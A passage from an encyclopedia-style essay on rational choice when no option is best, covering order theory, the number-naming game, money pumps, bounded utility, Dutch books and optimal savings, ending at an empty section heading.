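# Rational Choice When No Option Is Best or Worst

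## Orderings with no best or no worst element

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Its most familiar rule is to take the best available option, or one of the best if several tie. An agent can't follow this rule when no option is best. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and will receive that many extra days of pleasant life. Eleven days are better than ten, twelve are better than eleven, and so on without end, so no number is the best choice. Philosophers disagree about what this agent should rationally do. Some hold that the choice is badly posed, some that no answer is fully rational, and some that a good enough answer or a randomly chosen one is acceptable. Their arguments use a little order theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with rankings.

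### Terms

An agent strictly prefers x to y when x is better than y by the agent's own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most writers take it as part of the meaning of "better" that if x is better than y, then y is not better than x. Transitivity, acyclicity and completeness are further assumptions. Preferences are transitive if, whenever x is better than y and y is better than z, x is also better than z. They are acyclic if no series of options, each better than the next, leads back to its start. Transitive strict preferences are always acyclic, since a cycle would make some option better than itself. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Rankings of numbers by size have all of these properties.

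An option is a maximal element of a set if no option in the set is better than it. It is a greatest element if it is at least as good as every option in the set. A maximal element can fail to be greatest only if the agent cannot compare some of the options. In a complete ordering, the agent can compare them all, so maximal and greatest elements are the same and can be called "best". An option is a minimal element if it is not better than any option in the set. In a complete ordering, it can be called "worst".

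Utilities are numbers that represent a ranking, with larger numbers for better options. The supremum of a set of options is the smallest number that no option's utility exceeds. The set may or may not contain an option with that utility.

An ordering is well-founded if every non-empty set of options has a minimal element, and conversely well-founded if every non-empty set of options has a maximal element. Having a best option overall is weaker than being conversely well-founded, as one of the examples below shows.

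### Five sets of options

In each row of the table, larger numbers are better.

| Options | Worst | Best | Supremum | Well-founded | Conversely well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers: 0, 1, 2, … | 0 | none | none | yes | no |
| Negative integers: …, −3, −2, −1 | none | −1 | −1, reached | no | yes |
| All integers | none | none | none | no | no |
| Numbers from 0 up to but excluding 100 | 0 | none | 100, not reached | no | no |
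| Natural numbers plus one option T above them all | 0 | T | reached by T | yes | no |

The negative integers have no worst member, but −1 is the best. If they represent losses in dollars and an agent must accept one, the agent accepts the loss of one dollar. That option is best because no option ranks above it, however many rank below it. A missing worst option causes trouble only for a procedure that starts from the bottom, such as repeatedly eliminating the worst option.

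If larger numbers are better, the natural numbers have a worst element, 0, but no best one, because for any n, n + 1 is better. An agent that must choose one of them therefore breaks the rule "take the best" whichever it chooses. The same is true of the integers. They also have no worst element, but this doesn't make the choice any harder.

The numbers from 0 up to but not including 100 have a worst member, 0, but no best one. For any x in the set, the number halfway between x and 100 is also in the set and is better. The supremum is 100, which is not in the set. The set is also not well-founded, even though it has a worst member, because removing 0 leaves a subset with no least member. Halving any number in that subset gives a smaller one, as in the sequence 50, 25, 12.5 and so on.

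In the last row the agent should take T. (We can give option n the utility n/(n + 1) and T the utility 1. Using n itself as the utility of option n would leave no number large enough for T.) The ordering is not conversely well-founded, because the options below T form a chain 0, 1, 2, … that gets better forever. If T becomes unavailable, the agent is left with the ordering in the first row, which has no best option. This cannot happen in a conversely well-founded ordering, because every nonempty subset of the options has a maximal element.

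### Two short proofs

A chain that gets better forever is an infinite sequence of options x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which each is better than the one before. Every non-empty subset of the options has a maximal element exactly when there is no such chain.

One direction is immediate. If such a chain exists, the set of its members has no maximal element, because each member xₙ has a better one, xₙ₊₁, in the same set.

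For the other direction, suppose that some non-empty subset S has no maximal element. Let x₁ be any member of S. Since x₁ is not maximal, we can pick a better option x₂ from S. That option is not maximal either, so we can pick a better x₃, and so on. This gives an infinite chain in which each option is better than the one before.

The step "go on in this way" assumes that we can make infinitely many picks, each depending on the one before, even though nothing settles which of the better options to take. Mathematicians justify this step with the axiom of dependent choice, a weak form of the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, if every member of a non-empty set bears a given relation to at least one member of the set, there is an infinite sequence of members in which each term bears that relation to the next. Here the relation is "is worse than". For subsets of the natural numbers, the axiom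 is unnecessary because the rule "take the smallest of the better ones" determines every pick.

Exchange "better" and "worse" throughout, and the same argument shows that an ordering is well-founded exactly when no chain gets worse forever.

Another fact concerns complete strict orderings, in which one of any two different options is better than the other. If such an ordering is well-founded in both directions, it has only finitely many members. To see why, suppose that it had infinitely many. Well-foundedness guarantees a worst option, x₀. Set it aside. Infinitely many options remain, and they too have a worst, x₁, which is better than x₀. Set that aside as well, and continue. Taking finitely many options out of an infinite set never empties it, so the process yields x₀, x₁, x₂, … with each better than the last. This chain has no maximal element, which contradicts converse well-foundedness.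 (The worst option is unique at each stage, so this proof needs no axiom of choice.)

If an agent's ranking of infinitely many options is complete and strict, some selection from them has no best member or some selection has no worst. Both conditions are needed. If infinitely many options all tie, or no two are comparable, they contain no improving or worsening chain, so the set is well-founded in both directions.

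If preferences have no cycles, every finite menu has a maximal element. An agent can find one by starting from any option and moving to a better one until no better one exists. Without cycles the agent never returns to an earlier option, so this process ends after finitely many steps, at a maximal element. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, state the full result that, with finitely many alternatives, acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for maximal elements to exist. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give the example of choosing a party outfit. A finite wardrobe has at least one outfit of maximal utility, but an infinite one may not.

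### The number-naming game

*The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 forum post, describes a decision based on the natural numbers. The agent names a single finite number x, gains x units of utility, and the game ends. The players are celestial beings who can say any number, however long, without time or effort. For readers who don't accept this assumption, the post adds a device that compensates the speaker for exactly the utility lost by speaking.

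These stipulations matter because a human with a finite life might die partway through a very long number and gain nothing. Such a person has a best option, which balances the size of the number against the time it takes to say. The post acknowledges this and limits its claim to the hypothetical case.

An agent that never stops speaking receives nothing. Several commenters under the post thought it was rational to go on forever, since each further digit adds to the total. Those who replied pointed out that a further digit adds to the total only if the agent stops later. "Never stop" is an extra option in the ordering, worth 0. It ranks below the number 1, so it is not the T in the last row of the table, and the ordering still has no top. In waiting problems, such as the case of a wine that improves every year, an agent that never stops waiting also receives nothing.

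The post also describes a coin game. The player starts with 100 units of utility and may flip a coin any number of times. Heads triples the holding and tails wipes it out. Each additional flip therefore raises expected utility by half, so a plan to flip n times has an expected utility of 100 × (3/2)ⁿ. A plan of ten flips has an expected utility of about 5,767, but only one chance in 1,024 of leaving the player with anything. The plan to flip forever has an expected utility of zero. If the player ranks plans by expected utility, the finite plans are ordered like the natural numbers, and the unending plan again ranks last.

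One commenter blamed the problem on unbounded utility. In response, the post describes a variant in which the agent may name any number less than 100. Naming 99 is a mistake because the agent could have named 99.9, and naming 99.9 is a mistake because it could have named 99.9999999. Every utility in this game is below 100 and there is still no best choice, so banning unbounded utilities would not solve the problem.

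The variant lacks an endpoint. Brandl and Brandt use a theorem by Sonnenschein (1971), which states that continuous and convex preferences have a maximal element in every non-empty, compact and convex set of outcomes. On the number line, a compact convex set is an interval of finite length that includes both of its ends. The interval from 0 to 100 does not meet this condition if 100 is excluded. If 100 is included, the agent can name it as the best option.

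The two games hardly differ as rankings. If the utility n in the original game is replaced with 100 − 100/(n + 1), the options 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the utilities 0, 50, 66⅔, 75 and 80, and all later ones stay below 100, but the order of the options stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the numbers only record which option is better, any rescaling that preserves the order serves equally well. Calling one game bounded and the other unbounded requires an interval scale, on which differences between utilities are meaningful, as differences between temperatures are. Decision theorists usually get such a scale from an agent's preferences among lotteries.

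An interval scale lets us compare how much an agent gives up in the two games. In the bounded game, an agent who names 99.9 could have gained at most another 0.1. In the original game, there is no limit to how much more an agent who names a billion could have gained. Arntzenius and colleagues draw this contrast with an offer from God to live for any finite time one likes. If utility rises with length of life but stays under some bound, "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice, because a large enough number brings utility close to the bound. If utility is proportional to length of life, there is no bound to approach, and the advice is meaningful only relative to a stipulated threshold.

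### Harms of which none is the least

A choice among harms can lack a best option, just as the number-naming game does. Suppose that a worthwhile purpose requires some suffering, but any positive amount would serve. One unit would do, but so would half a unit, a quarter, or an eighth. Since less suffering is better, every option that serves the purpose has a better one, so there is no least harm and no best option. This case is easy to confuse with one in which harms grow without limit. There, no option is worst, but the agent can still choose the mildest, as in the example of the negative integers.

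Philosophers of religion have argued over whether there is a minimum amount of evil that God must permit. Almeida, in *On Evil's Vague Necessity*, defines the minimum evil necessary for divine purposes as the least amount such that any greater evil is unnecessary for them, and reports that Peter van Inwagen finds it implausible that there is any such amount. If van Inwagen is right, God has to set a limit somewhere, and any limit will permit more evil than the divine purposes need. Jordan (2011), in *Is the No-Minimum Claim True?*, denies this no-minimum claim and defends the denial against Andrew Cullison, who objects that human sentience is variable, and Michael Schrynemakers, who charges Jordan with neglecting vagueness.

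Jordan's reason is that morally significant suffering can be reduced only finitely many times. By the first proof above, if no chain of ever smaller sufficient harms goes on forever, some sufficient harm has no smaller one below it. Both sides therefore accept the order theory and disagree about whether suffering can be divided without end. Vagueness complicates this disagreement but seems to be a separate matter. The line between enough suffering and too little may be blurred, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains, which would leave it unsettled which amount is the least that suffices. This would not show that every sufficient amount has a definite smaller one below it.

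### Cycles and incomparable options

An agent can also lack a best option because its preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any trade she considers an improvement. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This is the money pump, the best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational.

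Each of the three stamps has a better one available, just as each number does in the number-naming game. The proof about improving chains did not use transitivity, so it also applies to the collector. The sequence A, C, B, A, C, B, … is an endless chain in which each stamp is better than the one before it. Unlike the chain of numbers, hers repeats the same three options. Without cycles, an improving chain can go on forever only if there are infinitely many options.

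A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates vote on budget proposals. Seventy prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. A fourth proposal, D, loses to both A and C, so for each of the four proposals, a majority prefers some other one. If the menu also includes mixtures of the proposals, and the delegates' preferences extend to mixtures in the way Brandl and Brandt assume, then no majority prefers any other option to a budget of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C.

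A cycle of preferences can look like endless improvement. In Warren Quinn's self-torturer case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells, a man wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which adds negligible pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each step seems worth taking, yet at the high settings he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. He therefore prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, which completes the cycle. There are only 1,001 settings, so if his preferences were acyclic, at least one setting would be unbeaten.

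The difference matters for deciding whether the preferences or the options are at fault. The money pump is open to dispute because it assumes that the stamps can be traded together with money and that the collector will always pay some sum for a swap, whatever trades came before. Still, a strong tradition in economics treats transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and on that view the stamp collector should revise her preferences. The player of the number-naming game has no preferences to revise, because preferring more utility to less is a perfectly orderly ranking, so if anything is at fault, it is the set of options.

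Incomparable options pose a different difficulty. A person may be unable to say whether the extinction of the giant panda would be better or worse than the destruction of the pyramids at Giza, and may not think them equally bad either. If one of the two must happen, both options are maximal, since neither is worse than the other, but there is no greatest element. A rule that forbids an option only when a better one is available permits both, whereas it forbids every option in the number-naming game. Further reflection can close some gaps in a ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but it doesn't help the player of the number-naming game, who already knows which of any two numbers is better.

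The two conditions can occur together. Suppose an agent can either choose any sum of money or save the panda, but cannot compare saving the panda with any sum. For every sum there is a better one, but no option is better than saving the panda. Saving the panda is therefore the only maximal element, though not a greatest one, and an agent who always chose a maximal element would save it. That may be the right choice, but it is a poor reason to save the panda that it is the one option the agent cannot compare with the others.

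### Having to choose

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses "decisional inescapability" to mean that people may have to make a choice whether or not they have finished judging. In the number-naming game, the player has finished judging and still has to choose. One commenter on *The Number Choosing Game* compared it to linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, where a problem may have no feasible solution, an optimum, or no upper limit. In the last case, the solver reports that the problem is unbounded and moves on, and the commenter recommended that a rational agent do the same. The reply was that an agent in the game can also report this, but "afterwards they still have to pick a number".

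Arntzenius and colleagues hold that whenever there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no univocal answer. We can still ask the weaker question of which options, if any, a rational agent may take. Every number the agent could name is worse than some other number it could have named just as easily, and naming none gains nothing, so it is no better than naming 0.

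## The view that such choices are badly posed

Perhaps the number-naming game has no best answer only because its description is incomplete. On this view, any description of a choice without a best option leaves out something that matters, such as the effort of speaking or the length of the agent's life. Once those facts are included, some option is best, and the rule "take the best" does not need to be replaced.

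Economists reason in a similar way about shoppers. *Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri, 2021) describes the standard case, in which a shopper has finite wealth, every price is positive, and the usual kinds of preference have a maximal element among the affordable bundles. But if one good is free and the shopper always wants more of it, then for every affordable bundle, another affordable bundle is better. Most economists would conclude that the price can't really be zero, rather than revise the theory of choice.

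### Conditions that guarantee a best option

The previous section showed that a finite menu has a maximal element whenever preferences have no cycles. For infinite menus, the usual guarantee is compactness. A set on the number line is compact if it lies between two numbers and contains all its limit points, like the interval from 0 to 100 with both ends included. More generally, a set is open if, for each of its members, it contains everything close enough to that member, and closed if the options outside it form an open set. A menu is compact if every family of open sets that covers it includes finitely many sets that also cover it.

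By the general form of Weierstrass's theorem, an upper semicontinuous utility function has a maximum on any non-empty compact set. Upper semicontinuity means that, for every level of utility, the options at or above that level form a closed set, so utility may jump up at a limit point but not down. Suppose the options are the interval from 0 to 100, where each number x below 100 has utility x and 100 itself has utility 0. The interval is compact, but no option is best, because utility rises towards 100 as x approaches 100 and then drops to 0. If 100 had utility 200 instead, it would be the best option.

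Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved without assuming utilities that a continuous acyclic relation has a maximal element on any compact set. Walker published a similar result in 1977. Continuity here means that for every option x, the set of options that x is better than, called the lower section of x, is open.

Suppose that a compact menu has no maximal element. Every option is then worse than some other option, so it lies in that option's lower section. The lower sections therefore cover the menu, and by compactness, the lower sections of finitely many options x₁, …, xₙ cover it. Each of these n options lies in one of those lower sections, so each is worse than another option on the list. But a finite list has a maximal element if preferences are acyclic, so the supposition was false. Weierstrass's theorem follows, because if utility is upper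 semicontinuous, the options with less utility than x form an open set.

In the game of naming a number below 100, the proof fails where it uses compactness. The lower sections of 50, 75, 87.5 and so on cover the whole menu, but any finite selection of them leaves out the numbers from some point up to 100.

Alcantud (2002), in *Characterization of the existence of maximal elements of acyclic relations*, weakened the compactness condition and showed that conditions of this kind characterise the existence of maximal elements. But whenever a menu has a maximal option m, some notion of closeness satisfies the theorem's conditions. We can count as open the whole menu and every set that leaves m out. The menu is then compact, because the only open set containing m is the whole menu, and every lower section is open, because no option is better than m. The theorem therefore gives an independent reason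 to expect a maximal option only where closeness already has a meaning, as it does for sums of money.

Sonnenschein's theorem, which the previous section used for the interval from 0 to 100, replaces acyclicity with convexity. As Brandl and Brandt stress, it requires no form of transitivity. The stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose she may also choose lotteries over the stamps, and prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the stamp she likes better. She then prefers no lottery to an equal chance of all three stamps. Brandl and Brandt use this to criticise the money pump, in which the dealer never offers her all the lotteries at once. If he did, she could take her favourite and would have no reason to trade it away. *When Non-transitive Relations Take Maxima and Competitive Equilibria Can't Be Beat* (Bergstrom 2003) generalised Sonnenschein's theorem and a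 related one by Ky Fan.

Convexity does not help in the naming games, since the interval from 0 up to but excluding 100 is already convex. Adding lotteries over the natural numbers does not help either, because for any lottery there is another that pays one unit more in every case.

Zorn's lemma guarantees that a partially ordered menu has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound in the menu. A chain is a set of options any two of which the agent can compare, and an upper bound is an option at least as good as everything in the chain. The lemma requires no notion of closeness between options. It is equivalent to the general axiom of choice and, like that axiom, provides no way of finding the maximal element.

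If an agent can compare all the options, the whole menu is a chain, and any upper bound for it is already a best option. The lemma is therefore useful only when some options are incomparable. In those cases, it shows that every option has a maximal one at least as good as it, which is stronger than showing that the menu has a maximal option. *On a Generalization of Markowitz Preference Relation* (2015) proves such a result for a ranking from portfolio theory, using compactness to find the upper bounds. The choice between saving the panda and taking any sum of money has a maximal option but lacks this stronger property. Saving the panda is maximal, but the sums of money form a chain with no upper bound, and no sum has a maximal option at least as good as it.

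The table compares the naming games with two other menus. The menu in the second row is compact because ever larger numbers count as approaching the option of never stopping.

| Menu | No cycles | Compact | Utility upper semicontinuous | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | yes | no | yes | none |
| Natural numbers plus "never stop", worth 0 | yes | yes | no | none |
| Numbers from 0 up to but excluding 100 | yes | no | yes | none |
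| Numbers from 0 to 100 inclusive | yes | yes | yes | 100 |
| Three stamps in a cycle | no | yes | no utility fits | none |

A critic of the naming game who wants to restore compactness must therefore choose the added endpoint carefully. "Never stop" completes the menu but is worth nothing, and the same is true of flipping forever in the coin game.

### Costs and finite speakers

The most natural fact to restore is that speaking takes time the agent values. In the game of naming a number below 100, suppose an agent can reach 50 in one second, 75 in two and 87.5 in three, halving the remaining distance each time, and that each second subtracts one unit from the payoff. Speaking for t whole seconds then yields 100(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) − t. The yields for one to seven seconds are 49, 73, 84.5, 89.75, about 91.9, about 92.4 and about 92.2, so six seconds is best. The sixth second adds about 1.56 units to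 the prize, but the seventh adds only about 0.78, which is less than the one unit it subtracts.

A cost produces a best option only if it eventually outgrows the gain. Suppose the prize equals the number written, with no upper limit, and each digit costs one unit. The best one-digit answer, 9, yields 8, the best two-digit answer yields 97, and the best three-digit answer yields 996. Each further digit multiplies the prize by about ten but adds only one to the cost, so the net payoff rises without limit and no answer is best.

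A limit on what the agent can do rules out an endless series of better options, however fast the prize grows. A speaker with a finite lifetime and a finite stock of distinguishable sounds can produce only finitely many utterances. If the speaker's preferences have no cycles, one of those utterances is at least as good as any other. This seems to be the strongest argument for the view, because it depends on what agents are like and makes no assumption about what they want. *The Number Choosing Game* avoids it only by stipulating that speaking takes the players no time or effort. Someone who holds that the choice is badly posed can reply that a theory of rational choice need not cover such players.

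The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a more general reason for suspicion, which Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, applies to decisions. Jaynes held that paradoxes arise when people assume an infinite set without constructing it as the limit of finite ones. Suppose we pick a cell at random from a grid with five columns and seven rows. The chance that its column number is smaller than its row number is 4/7. In an infinite grid, every row contains only finitely many cells that meet this condition, which suggests a chance of 0, but every column contains only finitely many that fail it, which suggests a chance of 1. The limit depends on how the finite grid grows. The chance approaches 1/2 if the grid stays square and 3/4 if it stays twice as tall as it is wide, so the problem is not fully specified by saying that the grid is infinite.

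When the naming game has a cap, the best answer is the cap itself. As the cap rises, the best answer grows without approaching any number available in the uncapped game, so by Jaynes's standard the capped games do not yield a solution to the uncapped one. Yudkowsky does not rule out the uncapped game, since he allows that he might live in an unbounded universe and have to deal with infinite games. His advice when no plan is optimal is to "just pick a number".

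### The demand for bounded utility

Some philosophers attribute the problem to the agent's utilities and require them to stay below some limit. Vann McGee's article "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) gives a well-known argument for this requirement. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers infinitely many bets on when that will happen. Dollars stand for units of utility.

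| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each later bet continues the pattern, with a loss one dollar more than the previous bet's gain. An agent who accepts every bet therefore loses exactly one dollar whatever happens. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gains $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. If tails never comes, the agent loses one dollar on bet 1.

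The first n bets together have an expected value of 2 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which rises towards $2 as n grows, but the complete set is worth −$1. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version with larger stakes in which every bet is worth one unit, so the first n bets are worth n and the complete set is still worth −1. Lopez-Wild quotes McGee's verdict that "no rational plan of action is available" when there are infinitely many bets and the utility scale is unbounded.

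A bound on utility rules out these bets, because their gains more than double each time and eventually exceed any limit. Lopez-Wild explains the mathematics using the dominated convergence theorem. If the running totals all stay within fixed limits, the theorem ensures that the expected value of the complete set of bets is the limit of the expected values of the first n bets, so favourable bets cannot add up to a certain loss.

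Requiring utility to be bounded rules out some preferences that seem coherent, such as those of Methuselah, an example from Arntzenius and colleagues. He prefers any nonzero chance of extra years of life, however small, to a certain dollar, as long as there are enough extra years. If the chance is one in a million, the extra years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. Since the chance can be arbitrarily small, his utilities have no finite bound. An agent with bounded utility can't have such preferences at every probability. If its bound is 100, it prefers an outcome worth 99.9 for certain to a 99.8 per cent chance of anything at all. Yudkowsky finds this kind of trade plainly wrong, though someone convinced by McGee may accept it as the lesser problem.

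Arntzenius and colleagues also doubt that unbounded utility is the source of the trouble. If each friend n in an endless line, numbered from 0, hands n dollars to the friend before, everyone ends up a dollar richer, and this doesn't require anyone's utility to be unbounded. They likewise split McGee's bets into small ones and distribute them among infinitely many people, each of whom risks one dollar for a gain of more than two. The bookmaker is still certain to profit. They say that these bets are favourable even to people with bounded utility, which seems right only for people who value a few dollars roughly in proportion to the amount, as many do.

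Later work has separated the case against some unbounded preferences from the case against large utilities as such. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and ranks gambles by expected value. The St. Petersburg gamble pays $2 if a coin's first heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. A version that stops after n flips is worth n dollars to her. The full gamble is better than each of these, so it is worth more than any finite sum. Yet it always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything she values above all finite sums. So no outcome could be worth exactly as much to her as the gamble.

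This leads Lin into a loss. She holds a St. Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for another whose payoff depends on an independent coin. She spends $50 travelling to make the swap, then learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has turned out to be worth $16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had turned out to be worth.

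Russell and Isaacs conclude that Lin violates what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countably infinite number of cases, each with positive probability. If an option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the stranger's, and she prefers the stranger's given any result for her own, but she cannot prefer each to the other overall. Russell and Isaacs say that the principle is compatible with infinite utilities, so it differs from a requirement that utilities be bounded.

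Their argument gives no reason to fault the player of the number-naming game. Lin is at fault for following a plan that is sure to turn out worse than staying at home, when no other plan dominates staying at home. In the naming game, every answer is worse than some other answer, which is itself worse than a third. Russell and Isaacs say that choosing a dominated strategy does not seem especially blameworthy when every strategy is dominated, and they place McGee's bets among such cases.

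A bound on utility does not guarantee a best option, as the earlier game of naming a number below 100 showed. In Yudkowsky's version with trades, an agent whose utility cannot exceed $1 holds $0.50 and may swap it for $0.75 tomorrow, then swap that for $0.875 the day after, and so on. Each swap is an improvement, but an agent who always swaps never collects any money.

The requirement would have to be much stronger to guarantee a best option on every menu. By the proof about improving chains in the previous section, the agent's ranking of all possible outcomes could contain no chain that gets better forever. An agent who distinguished only whole cents between 0 and 100 dollars would meet this condition, but one who always preferred amounts closer to 100 dollars would not. Preferring 99.995 dollars to 99.99 does not seem irrational, so the restriction seems to belong on the menus an agent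 can face rather than on its preferences.

### Saving for the future

The view that menus without a best option are badly posed is harder to accept because such menus don't occur only in stories about celestial beings. Economists encountered them while studying how much of its income a nation should save, a practical question that Frank Ramsey asked in 1928. A planner who saves more leaves less to consume now, but the extra capital raises output in every later year.

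Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, examined Jan Tinbergen's version of the savings problem. The planner chooses consumption C(t) at every future time t to maximise ∫U(C(t))dt, the total utility from now to infinity, with later utility given the same weight as earlier utility. Consumption is bK(t) − K′(t), where K is capital, b is output per unit of capital and K′ is the rate at which the nation adds to its capital. Unless utility falls towards zero over time, the total is infinite, and plans with infinite totals cannot be ranked by comparing those totals.

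So far the difficulty is that plans cannot be ranked, whereas in the naming game every option can be ranked but none is best. Chakravarty also considered a planner who looks only T years ahead, for whom there is a best plan, and examined what the best plans approach as T grows. In Tinbergen's model, they approach the plan of living at subsistence level and postponing extra consumption forever, which gives the lowest possible utility at every moment. This plan corresponds to never ceasing to speak in the naming game.

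Stopping at a finite date restores an optimum, but Chakravarty points out that the optimum depends heavily on the date and on the value the planner assigns to the capital left over. He notes that Roy Harrod had a finite period in mind because he assumed an atomic explosion would end the world. A planner who doesn't know when the world will end gets little guidance from a plan that is best only for one chosen date. The same problem also weakens the argument from capped versions of the naming game, where the best answer is just the cap.

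Ramsey avoided the infinite total by supposing that utility has an upper limit, which he called bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it. This works if the nation reaches bliss at a finite level of consumption, but the total shortfall may also be infinite if the nation only approaches bliss. If the shortfall is 1/C, where C is consumption, and C grows by the same amount each year, the total grows without limit, like a logarithm. Chakravarty objects that the existence of an optimum can then depend on which of several order-preserving utility scales one uses. For example, changing the shortfall to 1/C² keeps all levels of consumption in the same order but makes the total finite.

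Another repair is to give less weight to later utility, which works if growth is not too fast. Chakravarty found such repairs arbitrary. He thought the original problem was badly formulated, because a properly formulated choice must allow one to discriminate between the alternatives, but he saw little significance in changes that served only to make the mathematics soluble. He also noted that Tjalling Koopmans, in an earlier paper on impatience, had assumed that a best plan exists, and that this assumption implied that people must prefer earlier satisfaction to later. If that preference follows only from the assumption, it is a weak reason for a nation to care less about its descendants.

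Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, later treated whether an optimum exists as one of the questions to investigate. He thought optimal growth was too unfamiliar to choose a criterion in advance, and in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* he proposed working out what each criterion implies before choosing between them. A discussant in the same volume considered the case where time has no beginning or end. A stationary economy could then maximise utility over infinity only with a discount rate of zero, which would leave people no choice about how much weight to give the future. The discussant accepted the mathematics but called this conclusion fallacious.

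Landesman's 1995 case concerns a charitable trust that always does more good if it waits. Arntzenius and colleagues cite Landesman for a realistic variant of their puzzles. If, for example, the trust could save 200 lives today, its investments grew by 5 per cent a year and the cost of saving a life stayed the same, it could save 210 next year and about 326 in ten years. Whichever year the trustees might spend the money, a later year would be better, but if they never spend it they save nobody.

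A defender of the view will say that the trust example leaves out risk. If the trust has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, waiting a year multiplies the expected number of lives saved by 1.05 × 0.99, about 1.04, so there is still no best year to spend. If the chance is 5 per cent, the factor is 1.05 × 0.95, just under 1, and the trustees should spend at once. Risk therefore restores a best option only if it is large enough. A fall in investment returns or a rise in the cost of saving lives could also restore one, and over centuries one or the other seems very likely. The models of growth and giving show that careful people can write down a practical problem, include everything they know to be important and find no optimum, although they do not show that anyone has faced an infinite menu.

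### Whether the restriction is ad hoc

Arntzenius and colleagues consider three ways of restricting decision theory to avoid their puzzles: banning infinitely many options, requiring bounded utility, and ignoring agents who divide their beliefs among infinitely many possibilities. They call this a "craven line of retreat" and would accept it only as a last resort. They object that the bans seem ad hoc and that a separate ban for each puzzle would hide what the puzzles have in common. Satan's apple, another of their cases, arises even when utility is bounded, for instance.

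The best reply is that restricting menus to those with a best option can be justified without appeal to the puzzles. Real agents have finitely many distinguishable actions. Economists treat money as infinitely divisible because this simplifies the mathematics, but the simplification is harmless only while it preserves the features of the choice that matter. An agent who may name any whole number of cents below $100 should name $99.99. A model that allows every real number below 100 has no best option, so it is a poor model of that choice. A good model could allow every real number from 0 to 99.99 inclusive, which keeps $99.99 as the best option. On this view, compactness is a standard for idealising finite choices.

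This reply preserves the rule "take the best" for shoppers, trustees and governments, provided that someone can supply the missing limits. It doesn't extend to an agent who could name any number without giving anything up. Such an agent may be impossible, but its preferences are coherent and its menu is easy to describe. Calling its choice badly posed implies that decision theory does not apply to it, even though the theory already ranks any two of its options.

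## The view that no choice is fully rational

Suppose the number-naming game is a genuine choice and its description leaves nothing out. Whatever number the player names, they could have named a larger one without giving anything up. Some philosophers conclude that no answer is fully rational. On a strong version of this view, every answer is irrational, so the player cannot avoid acting irrationally. On a moderate version, no answer is rational or irrational without qualification, but some answers are more rational than others.

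### Irrational whatever the player does

A rational dilemma is a situation in which every available option is irrational. The argument that the number-naming game is a rational dilemma needs two premises. One is that it is irrational to take an option while knowing that a better one is available and requires no extra sacrifice. The other is that a player who understands the game always does this, whether by naming a number or by saying nothing.

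Most supposed dilemmas involve a conflict, as when someone has promised to be in two places at once. But in the number-naming game, the player has a single aim and no doubt about which of two numbers serves it better.

*The Number Choosing Game* does not quite call the game a dilemma. The post defines a perfectly rational agent, roughly, as one that maximises utility. By this standard, it argues, an agent who names x + 1 is more rational than an otherwise identical agent who names x. Since there is no largest number, a more rational agent is always possible, but a perfectly rational one is not. The post adds that no objective line separates rational answers from irrational ones, even if 2 seems stupid to us and a billion seems sensible.

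This view leads to a dilemma only if agents act irrationally whenever they fall short of perfect rationality, which isn't true in general. A chess player who misses the best move in a difficult position has played imperfectly, but perhaps not irrationally, because the better move was hard to see. The player of the number-naming game doesn't have that excuse, so the argument depends heavily on what the player knows.

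Several commenters objected that the post's conclusion follows from its definition of rationality alone. If being rational means maximising utility, then nobody can be rational where utility has no maximum. One commenter compared the game to the problem of finding a negative integer greater than 2, which even a perfectly rational agent could not solve. The comparison fails because no negative integer is greater than 2, whereas the player can name any number, including one larger than the one they named.

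The strong version also needs degrees of irrationality. If naming 1 and naming a trillion are both irrational, with no difference in degree, the player has no reason to prefer a trillion. A defender can reply that naming 1 is much more irrational. The strong and moderate versions then rank all the answers the same way and differ only on whether naming a trillion is irrational.

### Ranking the answers

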